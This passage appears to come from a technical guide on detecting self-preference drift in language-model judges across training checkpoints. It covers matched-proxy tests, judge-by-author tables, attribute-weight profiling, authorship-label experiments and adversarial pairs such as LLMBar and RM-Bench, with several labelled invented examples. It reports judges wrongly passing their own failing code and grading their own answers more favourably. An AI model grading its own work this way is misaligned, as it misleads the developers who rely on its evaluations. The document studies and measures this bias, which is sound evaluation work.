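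| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |

The excess grows with model size, although the larger models' figures come from only 50 to 70 examples each. Results varied in other families. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on the same questions, while Llama 3.2 3B preferred the proxies by 12.6 points.

The correction can also reverse a ranking of judges. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and labels from *Beyond the Surface*, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B had seemed the most biased of its family on general instructions. On questions where its answer was worse, it gave that answer an average preference of 49.8%, but it gave the proxies almost the same preference, so it was close to guessing at random. The 14B model, which had seemed nearly unbiased, had an excess of 9.2 points, and the 32B model had an excess of 11.9. This is the study's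 most important result for choosing between two checkpoints, because a measure that counts weak judges' guessing as bias can make a stronger judge look fairer even as its self-preference grows.

### Where matched proxies mislead

The test matches answers only by outcome, so it can pair a wrong answer containing a single arithmetic slip with one that makes no sense. If the judge's wrong answers are usually closer to correct than the proxies, some of the excess will come from the judge recognising quality. If the proxies are better, the test can hide real self-preference. On news summaries, the excess was 18 to 23 points below zero for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The proxies for GPT-4 included summaries by the newer DeepSeek-V3, which may have been better than GPT-4's even when both ranked below the rival's.

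Roytburg and colleagues checked this problem in several ways. A judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its proxies, so the test didn't usually pair weak judges with strong proxies. The findings also held when they used only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models with similar overall accuracy, though with wider margins of error. Leaving out proxies from the judge's own family made little difference. These checks are reassuring about the averages, but don't guarantee a good match for a particular checkpoint.

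For the subjective tasks (general instructions, translation and truthfulness), Roytburg and colleagues took their labels from the same three-model panel as *Beyond the Surface*. If that panel underrates the judge's style, it will label some of the judge's better answers as worse, and the judge will look biased for correctly choosing them.

Suppose, for example, that a judge with no bias toward its own answers gives an average preference of 0.90 to better answers and 0.40 to worse ones. Among answers labelled as worse, the label is wrong for 20% of the judge's own and 10% of the proxies. The average preference is then 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.50 for the judge's own answers and 0.45 for the proxies. The test would therefore show an excess of 0.05, caused entirely by the wrong labels.

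The source of the labels could have affected the published results. The excess was significant in 11 of the 14 combinations that used the three-model panel, but in 17 of the 36 with checkable answers. The sets labelled by the panel were also mostly larger, which makes small effects easier to detect, so the difference may not come from the labels. A developer should still give more weight to checkable questions and have people label at least a sample of the others.

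Proxies may also fail to show that a judge has come to favour all polished, model-written text. Its preference for its own answers and for the proxies could rise together, leaving the excess unchanged. Detecting this drift requires other tests, such as pairs in which the worse answer is more polished.

### Two checkpoints compared

The raw bias of a judge is its average preference for its own answers minus the share of pairs in which they are better. Roytburg and colleagues split it into credit that the judge didn't earn and merit that it failed to recognise:

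raw bias = (1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, *e* is the judge's average preference for its own answer when that answer is better, and *u* is the same average when that answer is worse.

In this invented example, a developer tests two checkpoints of the same judge:

| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better (*a*) | 60% | 70% |
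| Preference for own answer when better (*e*) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Preference for own answer when worse (*u*) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Preference for proxy | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average preference for own answer | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Expected accuracy | 76% | 80% |
| Raw bias | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Excess over proxy | 4 points | 14 points |

The raw bias is 0.40 × 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.12 for the first checkpoint and 0.30 × 0.55 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.13 for the second. The raw bias barely changes because the second checkpoint has fewer of its own answers that are worse and that it could wrongly favour. Accuracy rises by four points, mostly because the model writes better. The excess over the proxy more than triples, so the second checkpoint favours its own mistakes much more than it favours other models' mistakes.

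This conclusion depends on the proxy. If the second checkpoint's preference for proxies had risen to 0.51, the excess would still be four points, and the rise in *u* from 0.45 to 0.55 would suggest that the remaining questions were harder rather than that the judge favoured itself more. A developer can also hold the questions constant by reporting the excess on those that both checkpoints got wrong.

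The test needs a large set of questions because it uses only those on which the judge's own answer is worse. Of 1,000 questions, 400 are usable at the first checkpoint and 300 at the second. If the differences between *s*(own) and *s*(proxy) have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for the ten-point rise is about ±6 points. With 100 questions, it would be about ±19 points, too wide to distinguish the two checkpoints.

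Another possible explanation is that the second checkpoint has learned to write more convincing mistakes, as the language model in Zhou's experiment did. Its wrong answers would then appeal to any judge more than the proxies do. To check, the developer can have the first checkpoint grade the second one's answers and the same proxies. If the first checkpoint shows an excess of 10 points on them, most of the 14 points comes from the answers. If it shows no excess, the judge has changed.

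### A table of judges and authors

Having each judge grade every author's answers extends this check to a whole training run. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used such a design to study four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, producing 9,312 judgments. No model graded its own answers, so the study measures judges' favour toward their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* also covers this kind of favour, for rubric-based grading.

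The results form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each author. Each cell holds the share of comparisons that the judge awards to that author, with a verdict that flips counting as half. Comparing cells along a row is a misleading test of bias because the differences also reflect the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of their comparisons and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16.0 points. The Yi judge's gap was −0.4 points. Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, so the gaps alone don't show that the Qwen judge is more biased. Across the four families, the gaps had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

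Each column shows how different judges scored the same answers. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4%, 7.6 points less than the Qwen judge did. They gave Yi's answers 42.1%, also 7.6 points less than the Yi judge did, so the two families were equally biased. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

Suppose each cell is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the judge, an effect of the author (*b*) and an extra term for that combination of judge and author (*g*). With four families and effects defined to average zero, the gap along the row is 4/3 × (*b* + *g*) and the gap down the column is 4/3 × *g*, so the column gap does not depend on the author's strength.

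These judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Reversed verdicts count as ties, so this probably hid some of their favouritism. The judges matched human consensus on only 57.1% of the items that Awuni and colleagues checked. But controlling for the human labels didn't weaken the family effect, which suggests that differences in answer quality don't explain it.

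The same design can track one judge through training. This is an inference from Awuni and colleagues' table and the matched-proxy test, and neither study tried it. The developer saves the judge at several checkpoints and collects answers to the same questions from every checkpoint and from several outside models. Every judge checkpoint then compares every author's answers with those of one fixed outside rival. In the following invented example, each number is the percentage of comparisons that the author wins:

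| | Checkpoint 1's answers | Checkpoint 2's answers | Checkpoint 3's answers | Weaker outside model | Stronger outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Judge at checkpoint 1 | **52** | 58 | 66 | 50 | 66 |
| Judge at checkpoint 2 | 52 | **64** | 68 | 50 | 66 |
| Judge at checkpoint 3 | 51 | 63 | **78** | 50 | 66 |

In the bold cells, the judge and author match. The first judge scores its own answers two points higher than equally good answers from the weaker outside model. The third judge scores its own answers 12 points higher than equally good answers from the stronger outside model. For the second judge, a fair comparison is the midpoint between the two outside models, 58, and it scores its own answers six points above that. The increase from two to six to 12 points shows that the judge is drifting toward its current style.

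The test needs outside models because a judge can also score its own answers higher when it becomes more sensitive to quality. If that were the only change in the third judge, and its verdicts now matched the reference labels, it would give checkpoint 3's answers 70, up from the first judge's 66. But it would also raise the stronger outside model from 66 to 70. In the example, the outside model stays at 66, so greater sensitivity to quality can't explain the rise in the third judge's score for checkpoint 3. The first judge gives checkpoint 3 and the stronger outside model the same score of 66, so checkpoint 3's answers have not become unusually persuasive.

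A judge may also favour checkpoints close to its own. The third judge gives checkpoint 2's answers 63, compared with 58 from the first judge, probably because neighbouring checkpoints write alike. If later judges favour every checkpoint over equally good outside models, they have become biased toward the whole line of models. A developer who checked only whether scores peak when a checkpoint grades its own answers would underestimate that change.

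The full table requires 5 × 8 × 500 × 2 = 40,000 verdicts if five checkpoints serve as both judges and authors, three outside models serve only as authors, and each pair of answers to 500 questions appears in both orders. Using only the first, middle and last checkpoints reduces this to 18,000. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical framework that estimates model quality and judge biases together, which may suit such a table. As before, the uncertainty estimate should resample whole questions.

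### Tests that name the author

Some developers publish their own tests of self-preference. In April 2026, Anthropic released a system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that card, Anthropic tested whether its models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. The effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. It was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older, smaller model.

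Outside researchers have also found little favouritism in one practical setting. *The Quiet Bundling* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents, and neither rated its own company's code more favourably.

The system card's test measures how an author's name affects a judge's grades, which can differ from the judge's preference for its own answers when it grades blind. Judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 places when grading blind and by 1.15 when Ansari and colleagues showed them who had written each answer. A test that compared only these two conditions would have missed almost all of that preference.

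The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the judges showed no average self-preference in blind grading, but they scored choices higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. So if a judge will grade anonymous answers in practice, finding that its scores change little when the author is named is weak evidence that it grades its own answers fairly.

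## Finding out what changed: perception, priorities or recognition of authorship

Self-preference can rise for several reasons. The new checkpoint may read answers differently, for example by missing errors that the old one caught. It may read them the same way but give more weight to length or warmth. Or it may respond to signs that it wrote an answer. A developer can separate these causes by asking the judge about one quality at a time and by changing one feature of the answers at a time.

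### Perception and prioritization

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide a verdict into two parts. Perception is how a judge compares two answers on single attributes, such as which is more specific or more correct. Prioritization is how much each attribute counts toward the overall choice. In September 2026 they applied this division to 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources.

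Each judge picked the better answer in every pair. It also answered 87 separate questions about the pair, such as which answer is more detailed, more polite or more factually accurate. The judge had to say which answer has more of the attribute, whether or not that makes it better. Cao and colleagues asked each question with the two answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. They recorded a reading of +1 if the judge chose answer A both times, −1 if it chose answer B both times, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer.

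They then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's own verdicts:

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each *d* is the judge's reading of one attribute, each *w* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is a constant, and σ, as before, turns the sum into a probability. Suppose only correctness and length count, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and *b* is zero. If A is correct and B is longer, the judge picks A with probability σ(2 − 0.5), or 82%. If the weight on length rises to 1.5, the probability falls to 62%, although the judge still reads A as correct. The models predicted about 82% of the judges' verdicts on data left out of the fit.

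### What judges agree on

Judges that chose different winners often agreed on the answers' attributes. Cao and colleagues compared 19 judges, after excluding two small ones that picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute readings, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. All 19 read B as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reading found A more insightful.

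The 85.9% figure covers only readings on which both judges were consistent, about 22% of the possible readings when the winners differed. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement fell to 69.5%. On a matched set of pairs, single readings of attributes agreed no more often than overall verdicts did (76.5% versus 76.7%). It is therefore fair to say that the judges perceive the clear cases alike, but not that they perceive everything alike.

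Agreement also varied widely around the average, depending on the attribute. When two of the 21 judges chose different winners, they agreed 92.5% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was correct and 64.2% on which answer was more factually accurate. Coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Part of this difference is probably a selection effect, because correctness weighs heavily in most verdicts and judges that pick different winners are therefore likely to have assessed it differently. On all pairs, including those where the judges chose the same winner, they agreed on final-answer correctness 88.1% of the time. Still, disagreements about correctness can reveal differences in skill, because two judges that disagree about the answer to a sum can't both be right.

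### How agreement can rise without better perception

Cao and colleagues found that the weights were stable within each judge, with a reliability of 0.91 or higher when fitted on two halves of the data, but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Two generations of one model family can evidently have different priorities, since Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

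Cao and colleagues then kept every attribute reading fixed and learned new weights from each source's reference labels. On pairs not used in the fitting, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved, even though their perception hadn't changed. A five-point rise in agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a new checkpoint reads answers more accurately.

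Much of the gain came from the RM-Bench pairs, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. The better answer in these pairs was always plain and the worse one elaborately formatted, so weights against length and formatting were almost enough to reproduce the labels. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points. On JudgeBench, which includes questions with checkable answers, reweighting reduced average agreement from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi K3's agreement fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Judges gave few consistent attribute readings on JudgeBench, so the weighted sum probably lost information that they had used in their own verdicts.

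The right weights also depend on the standard. Choosing the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, which AI models labeled, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, which includes comparisons based on correctness. A change in weights is drift only if it moves the judge away from the stated standard. If the written criteria call for brevity and the new checkpoint gives length less weight, the judge has improved even though its perception hasn't improved.

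### A test for two checkpoints

Cao and colleagues compared different judges rather than checkpoints of one judge, so using their method to find out what training changed is an inference. It could work as follows:

1. Choose six to twelve attributes. Some should have checkable answers, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Others should cover likely tastes, such as length, formatting and warmth.
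2. Have both checkpoints choose the better answer in each pair and read every attribute in separate calls, in both orders. With ten attributes and 1,000 pairs, the readings take 40,000 calls.
3. Compare the checkable readings with the facts. Count an inconsistent reading as wrong, so that a judge can't raise its score by becoming inconsistent on hard pairs.
4. Fit each checkpoint's weights to its own readings and verdicts, then divide them by their average size. A judge that becomes less noisy has larger weights across the board, even if its priorities stay the same.
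5. Repeat the fit on resampled questions to see how much the weights vary by chance.

If a model judges checkable attributes more accurately while giving each the same weight in its grades, that suggests it has become more skilled. If its judgments of those attributes stay the same but the weights change, its priorities have changed, and the developer has to compare the new priorities with the stated standard.

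In this invented example, each pair has one correct answer, and the two answers differ in length. The judge always perceives length correctly, and correctness has a weight of 2.

| | Correctness readings that are right | Weight on length | Verdicts right when the longer answer is correct | Verdicts right when the shorter answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 80% | 0.5 | 78% | 67% |
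| New judge, better perception | 90% | 0.5 | 85% | 74% |
| New judge, changed priorities | 80% | 1.5 | 85% | 50% |

Both new judges gain seven points when the longer answer is correct. On a test set of mostly such pairs, both judges' overall accuracy would rise, but the attribute readings would still show which judge had become more skilled.

The developer has to fit the weights to the judge's own readings. Fitting them to the true facts would make better perception look like a change in priorities. In the example, the weight on correctness would rise from about 1.0 to 1.4 only because the judge recognises correct answers more often.

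A small test set also limits how many weights the developer can estimate. The weights were reliable across the full collection. When Cao and colleagues fitted them within single sources of about 600 to 4,500 pairs, the weights from two halves of the data matched much less closely, with ceilings on the correlation of 0.19 to 0.78. Using fewer attributes helps and may reduce agreement only slightly. Reweighting six well-chosen attributes brought Qwen3.5-27B to 73.3% agreement, compared with 74.3% for all 87. The developer should also merge attributes that usually occur together, such as depth and detail, because the regression can move weight from one to the other with almost no effect on its predictions.

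The weights describe the model's behaviour rather than its inner workings. A large weight on length means that length helps predict the verdict, but the model may be responding to something else that long answers tend to have. When Cao and colleagues added six criteria to the prompt of Qwen3.5-4B, its agreement with the labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, even though its weights moved further from those that best fitted the labels. Its original readings also predicted its new verdicts less well.

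### When taste changes what a judge perceives

The test assumes that a judge's taste affects its weights but not its readings. That assumption fails if the judge perceives its own answers as more correct than they are. In April 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* showed that this can happen even on narrow factual questions. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged whether each answer met a single criterion. For the coding tasks, which came from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, each criterion was one of 5,685 hidden tests, and running the code showed whether it passed.

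The study's main measure is based on how often a judge passes criteria that an answer fails. It divides the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests that its own code failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed, a ratio of about 20. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 29.7% and 16.6%, a ratio of 1.8. The effect was much weaker on IFEval, a set of simple instructions such as avoiding commas. All but one of the judges had ratios above 1, but only two ratios were clearly different from 1.

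Strong models may leave errors that are harder to spot. To check this, the researchers looked at tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's, depending on the other model. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. As Kim and colleagues suggested, a judge may also pass its own bug because it would make the same mistake again, rather than because it favors its own style.

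A developer can check for this by splitting the errors in step 3 by author. If the new checkpoint mistakes wrong answers for correct ones more often, but only when they are its own or resemble its own, its perception has become biased, even if the fitted weights are steady. If it also misjudges another model's answer that contains the same mistake, the likely cause is a gap in its knowledge. Other models' answers that contain the same mistake can serve as proxies in the matched-proxy test.

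### Familiar wording or self-recognition

Two explanations of self-preference date from 2024. The first is familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges favour text they can easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own answers easily. The second is self-recognition, the idea that a judge favours its own writing because it recognises it. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models which recognised their own text better also favoured it more, and that fine-tuning could strengthen both tendencies. The models in that work are now old, so both explanations are best treated as hypotheses to test on a current judge.

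If a judge favors its own answers because they are familiar, it should give another model's answer the same advantage when it finds that answer equally predictable. If recognition is the cause, the advantage should go to the answers the judge identifies as its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested for effects of length, predictability and recognition of authorship. The researchers recalculated the ratio for answers of similar length or predictability, and asked the judges whether they had written each answer. The predictability and recognition checks cover only the nine open-weight judges.

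| Judge's own answers | Ratio on code | Ratio on health questions | Ratio on simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Longest quarter | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Most predictable quarter | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Recognised as its own | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Not recognised as its own | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

The ratio of 1.48 for the most predictable quarter is evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation, but the check is coarse. A judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within that quarter, and too few of them fell in the other quarters to give reliable figures.

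Recognition separated the ratios more clearly on code. But a judge's favorable assessment of a program may make it more likely both to pass the program and to label it as its own, in which case recognition results from the favorable assessment rather than causing it. The longest answers had the highest ratio, perhaps because errors are harder to find in long programs. The health results are weaker evidence because a panel of five models supplied the reference labels.

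Changing the model's internal activity hasn't settled the question either. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They then used two methods to push it away from biased verdicts, both of which added a fixed adjustment, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. With authorship hidden, each method reversed 97% of the cases in which the model had wrongly chosen its own summary. But one method also reversed 47% of the cases in which that choice was right, and the other reversed 87%. The adjustment mostly made the model choose its own summary less often, whether or not that summary was better.

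### What a label of authorship does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes an experiment from August 2026 that removed the judge's own wording. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, and did so 30 times. They then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the selections still had a recognisable pattern.

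When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.06.

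Next, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with others that it had scored almost equally. They told the judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. The average scores were:

| | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

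The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true source changed it by about 0.02. The second figure is small partly because the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own blind scores, so it isn't separate evidence that the judges were fair when they graded blind.

Six judges scored selections higher with an "own" label and lower with an "other" label than they did blind. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

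The effect also depended on the criterion. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave judges different things to favour. Code contains a model's writing habits and its misunderstandings of the problem, and both can remain even when the judge doesn't know who wrote it. The story selections contained only sentences someone else had written. The researchers argue that familiarity should still have produced self-preference, because each model has typical choices. Its absence is evidence against a preference for familiar choices, but it is little evidence about familiar wording, since every model used the same sentences.

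The studies also controlled for quality in different ways. Hidden tests show whether each program is correct, without relying on anyone's opinion. The story experiment had no correct answers, so it estimated quality from the judges' own scores, and any taste the judges shared counted as quality. The familiarity study used human ratings, which reflect human tastes instead.

Finally, a judge can respond to the information a label gives about the author without preferring its own style. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, judges barely responded to the authors' names. That study named real models and had judges rank eight answers together, while the story experiment labelled one selection at a time and named no model. Either difference could explain why labels mattered in the story experiment but hardly at all in the other study. A developer therefore can't assume that the cause found in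 one of these studies applies to a new checkpoint.

### Four practical checks

These checks need to compare both checkpoints on the same answers and with the same measure, such as how often the judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse according to the reference label.

The developer hides authorship by removing model names, stock phrases and any formatting that presents an answer as the judge's own earlier reply. Running the judge with and without these signs shows how much they affect its grades. The result matters most if the judge will see them in practice, for example when it reviews its own draft.

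To test how the judge responds to labels, the developer shows it every answer three times, once with no label, once labelled as the judge's own and once labelled as another model's. The answer is identical each time, so the difference in score between the two labelled versions is the effect of the label. Comparing both with the unlabelled version shows whether the judge raises scores for answers labelled as its own, lowers them for answers labelled as another model's, or does both.

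For the paraphrase check, a model unrelated to either checkpoint rewrites both answers in each pair. The developer then confirms that correct answers are still correct and wrong ones still wrong, since a rewrite can fix an error or add one. Suppose the old checkpoint prefers its own worse answer 45% of the time with the original wording and 43% after paraphrasing, and the new checkpoint's rates are 55% and 46%. Self-preference rose ten points on the originals but only three on the paraphrases, so about seven points of the rise depended on the wording.

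The developer matches length by selecting pairs of answers whose lengths differ by no more than about 10%. Cutting the longer answer instead could remove something that made it better.

If one cause is responsible for the whole effect, self-preference should respond as follows:

| Cause | Hide authorship | Swap labels | Paraphrase both answers | Match length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs or labels of authorship | Falls | Follows the label | No change | No change |
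| Familiar or recognised wording | No change | No change | Falls | No change |
| Preference for long answers, when the judge writes long ones | No change | No change | No change if the lengths stay the same | Falls |
| Same mistake in writing and judging | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Paraphrasing makes an answer both less familiar to the judge and harder for it to recognise as its own, so it can't separate familiarity from self-recognition. To separate them, the developer can compare the judge's own answers with answers from other models that are equally good and just as predictable to the judge. If the judge still favours its own, familiarity alone doesn't explain the preference. This comparison requires the probabilities the judge gives to each word, which a developer who trains the judge will have.

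## Testing accuracy and confidence on pairs that pull against the judge's taste

A developer can also look for drift directly with adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer has the surface qualities that the judge tends to like. A judge can't score well on these pairs by following its taste.

If a judge does clearly worse than guessing on adversarial pairs, something is biasing it toward the wrong answer. A judge that simply couldn't tell which answer was better would do about as well as guessing.

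### Building the pairs

The simplest version starts from questions with checkable answers. For each question, the developer takes one right answer and one wrong answer, and an unrelated model writes a plain and a polished version of both. These four texts give three kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Right answer | Wrong answer | Taste favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Plain | Polished | The wrong answer |
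| Control | Polished | Plain | The right answer |
| Neutral | Same style as the wrong one | Same style as the right one | Neither |

All three kinds use the same right and wrong answers, so the difficulty of the question largely cancels out when the developer compares them. As with paraphrases, the developer should recheck every rewritten version.

The wrong answers should be polished in the way the judge is suspected of favoring. If the attribute weights for length or warmth have risen, the wrong answers should be longer or warmer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, for example, used another model to lengthen the wrong answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that automatically finds features unrelated to quality that sway a reward model (a language model trained to give each answer a single score), then writes them into the worse answer of a pair. These pairs are used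 for training, but the same method could produce test items.

A second type of pair tests whether the judge prefers its own writing. In the adversarial pairs, another model's answer is right and the judge's own answer is wrong, and in the control pairs the reverse is true. To use the same questions for both kinds of pair, the developer can sample several answers per question from each model and keep the questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

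The developer shouldn't choose the pairs by looking at the old judge's mistakes. If the set contains only pairs the old judge got wrong, the old judge scores 0% by construction, and even random guessing looks like a large improvement. An unrelated judge can filter the pairs instead.

A few hundred pairs are enough to detect a large change. For example, if the two checkpoints are tested on 200 adversarial pairs and exactly one of them is right on 50 of those pairs, a 15-point fall in accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points.

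### LLMBar and RM-Bench

Two public sets established this kind of test. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the older one, LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, only one answer follows the instruction. The set has 100 natural pairs, drawn from existing preference datasets, and 319 adversarial ones.

The researchers made the adversarial pairs in four ways:

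- **Neighbor (134 pairs).** They searched a dataset for an instruction similar to the original but different in what it asks. A weak model answered the original, and the wrong answer was a stronger model's or a person's reply to the similar instruction. The result is a good answer to the wrong question.
- **GPTInst (92 pairs).** GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, and ChatGPT answered it.
- **GPTOut (47 pairs).** GPT-4 wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect.
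- **Manual (46 pairs).** The researchers wrote the pairs by hand.

For the first three subsets, four ChatGPT-based judges then graded each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand, correcting or removing those without a clearly better answer. In a sample of 60 adversarial pairs, two experts who hadn't built the set agreed on 57. This rate is far higher than on most preference data, so disagreement over the standard explains few of the judges' errors.

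GPT-4 with a basic prompt was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. The best prompt raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 82.8%. One early reward model scored 68.0% on the natural pairs and 31.1% on the adversarial ones, so it was judging by something other than the instruction. ChatGPT also scored below chance on the adversarial pairs, but its result is less informative because the filter had removed many of the pairs it could judge correctly.

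*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the three-way design above. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the right and wrong answers, so a judge can't succeed by preferring the stronger author. For chat questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into an answer, and people checked that the original was correct and the altered version wasn't. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers used answer keys or unit tests to find one right and one wrong attempt. Safety questions used a different standard, under which the better answer refused a harmful request or helped with a harmless one that sounded alarming.

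Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine combinations. The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in hard pairs. The best reward model of 2024 by average score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones.

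Judges have improved a lot since then. The newer Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1%, according to figures collected in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The judge in *J-Zero* reached about 90% on hard pairs.

Reasoning probably accounts for part of the progress. Zeng and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy on adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%, because the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for Qwen 3 4B, a small model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on Chat Hard, a set that consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat pairs. A developer hopes to see the same pattern in a new checkpoint, with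 a large gain on adversarial pairs and no loss elsewhere.

### Separating skill from taste with two accuracies

Accuracy on adversarial pairs can rise because a judge has become more skilled or because its taste has weakened. The control pairs help to tell these apart. In the simple model of a judge, quality and taste pull together on control pairs and against each other on adversarial ones. If the noise follows a bell curve, and *z* is the point on that curve below which a given share of cases lies, then:

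z(control accuracy) = (pull of quality + pull of taste) / noise

z(adversarial accuracy) = (pull of quality − pull of taste) / noise

Half the sum of the two *z* values therefore estimates skill, and half the difference estimates taste, both in units of noise. For the first Skywork model, *z* is 1.23 for easy pairs and −0.09 for hard ones, which gives a skill of 0.57 and a taste for elaborate style of 0.66.

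Work by Wang and colleagues shows why both figures matter. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, then retrained it after reweighting the training pairs to make it worse on RM-Bench's easy pairs and better on its hard pairs. Across five runs, average accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy pairs. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Estimated skill | Estimated taste |
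|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, new weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.35 | −0.16 |

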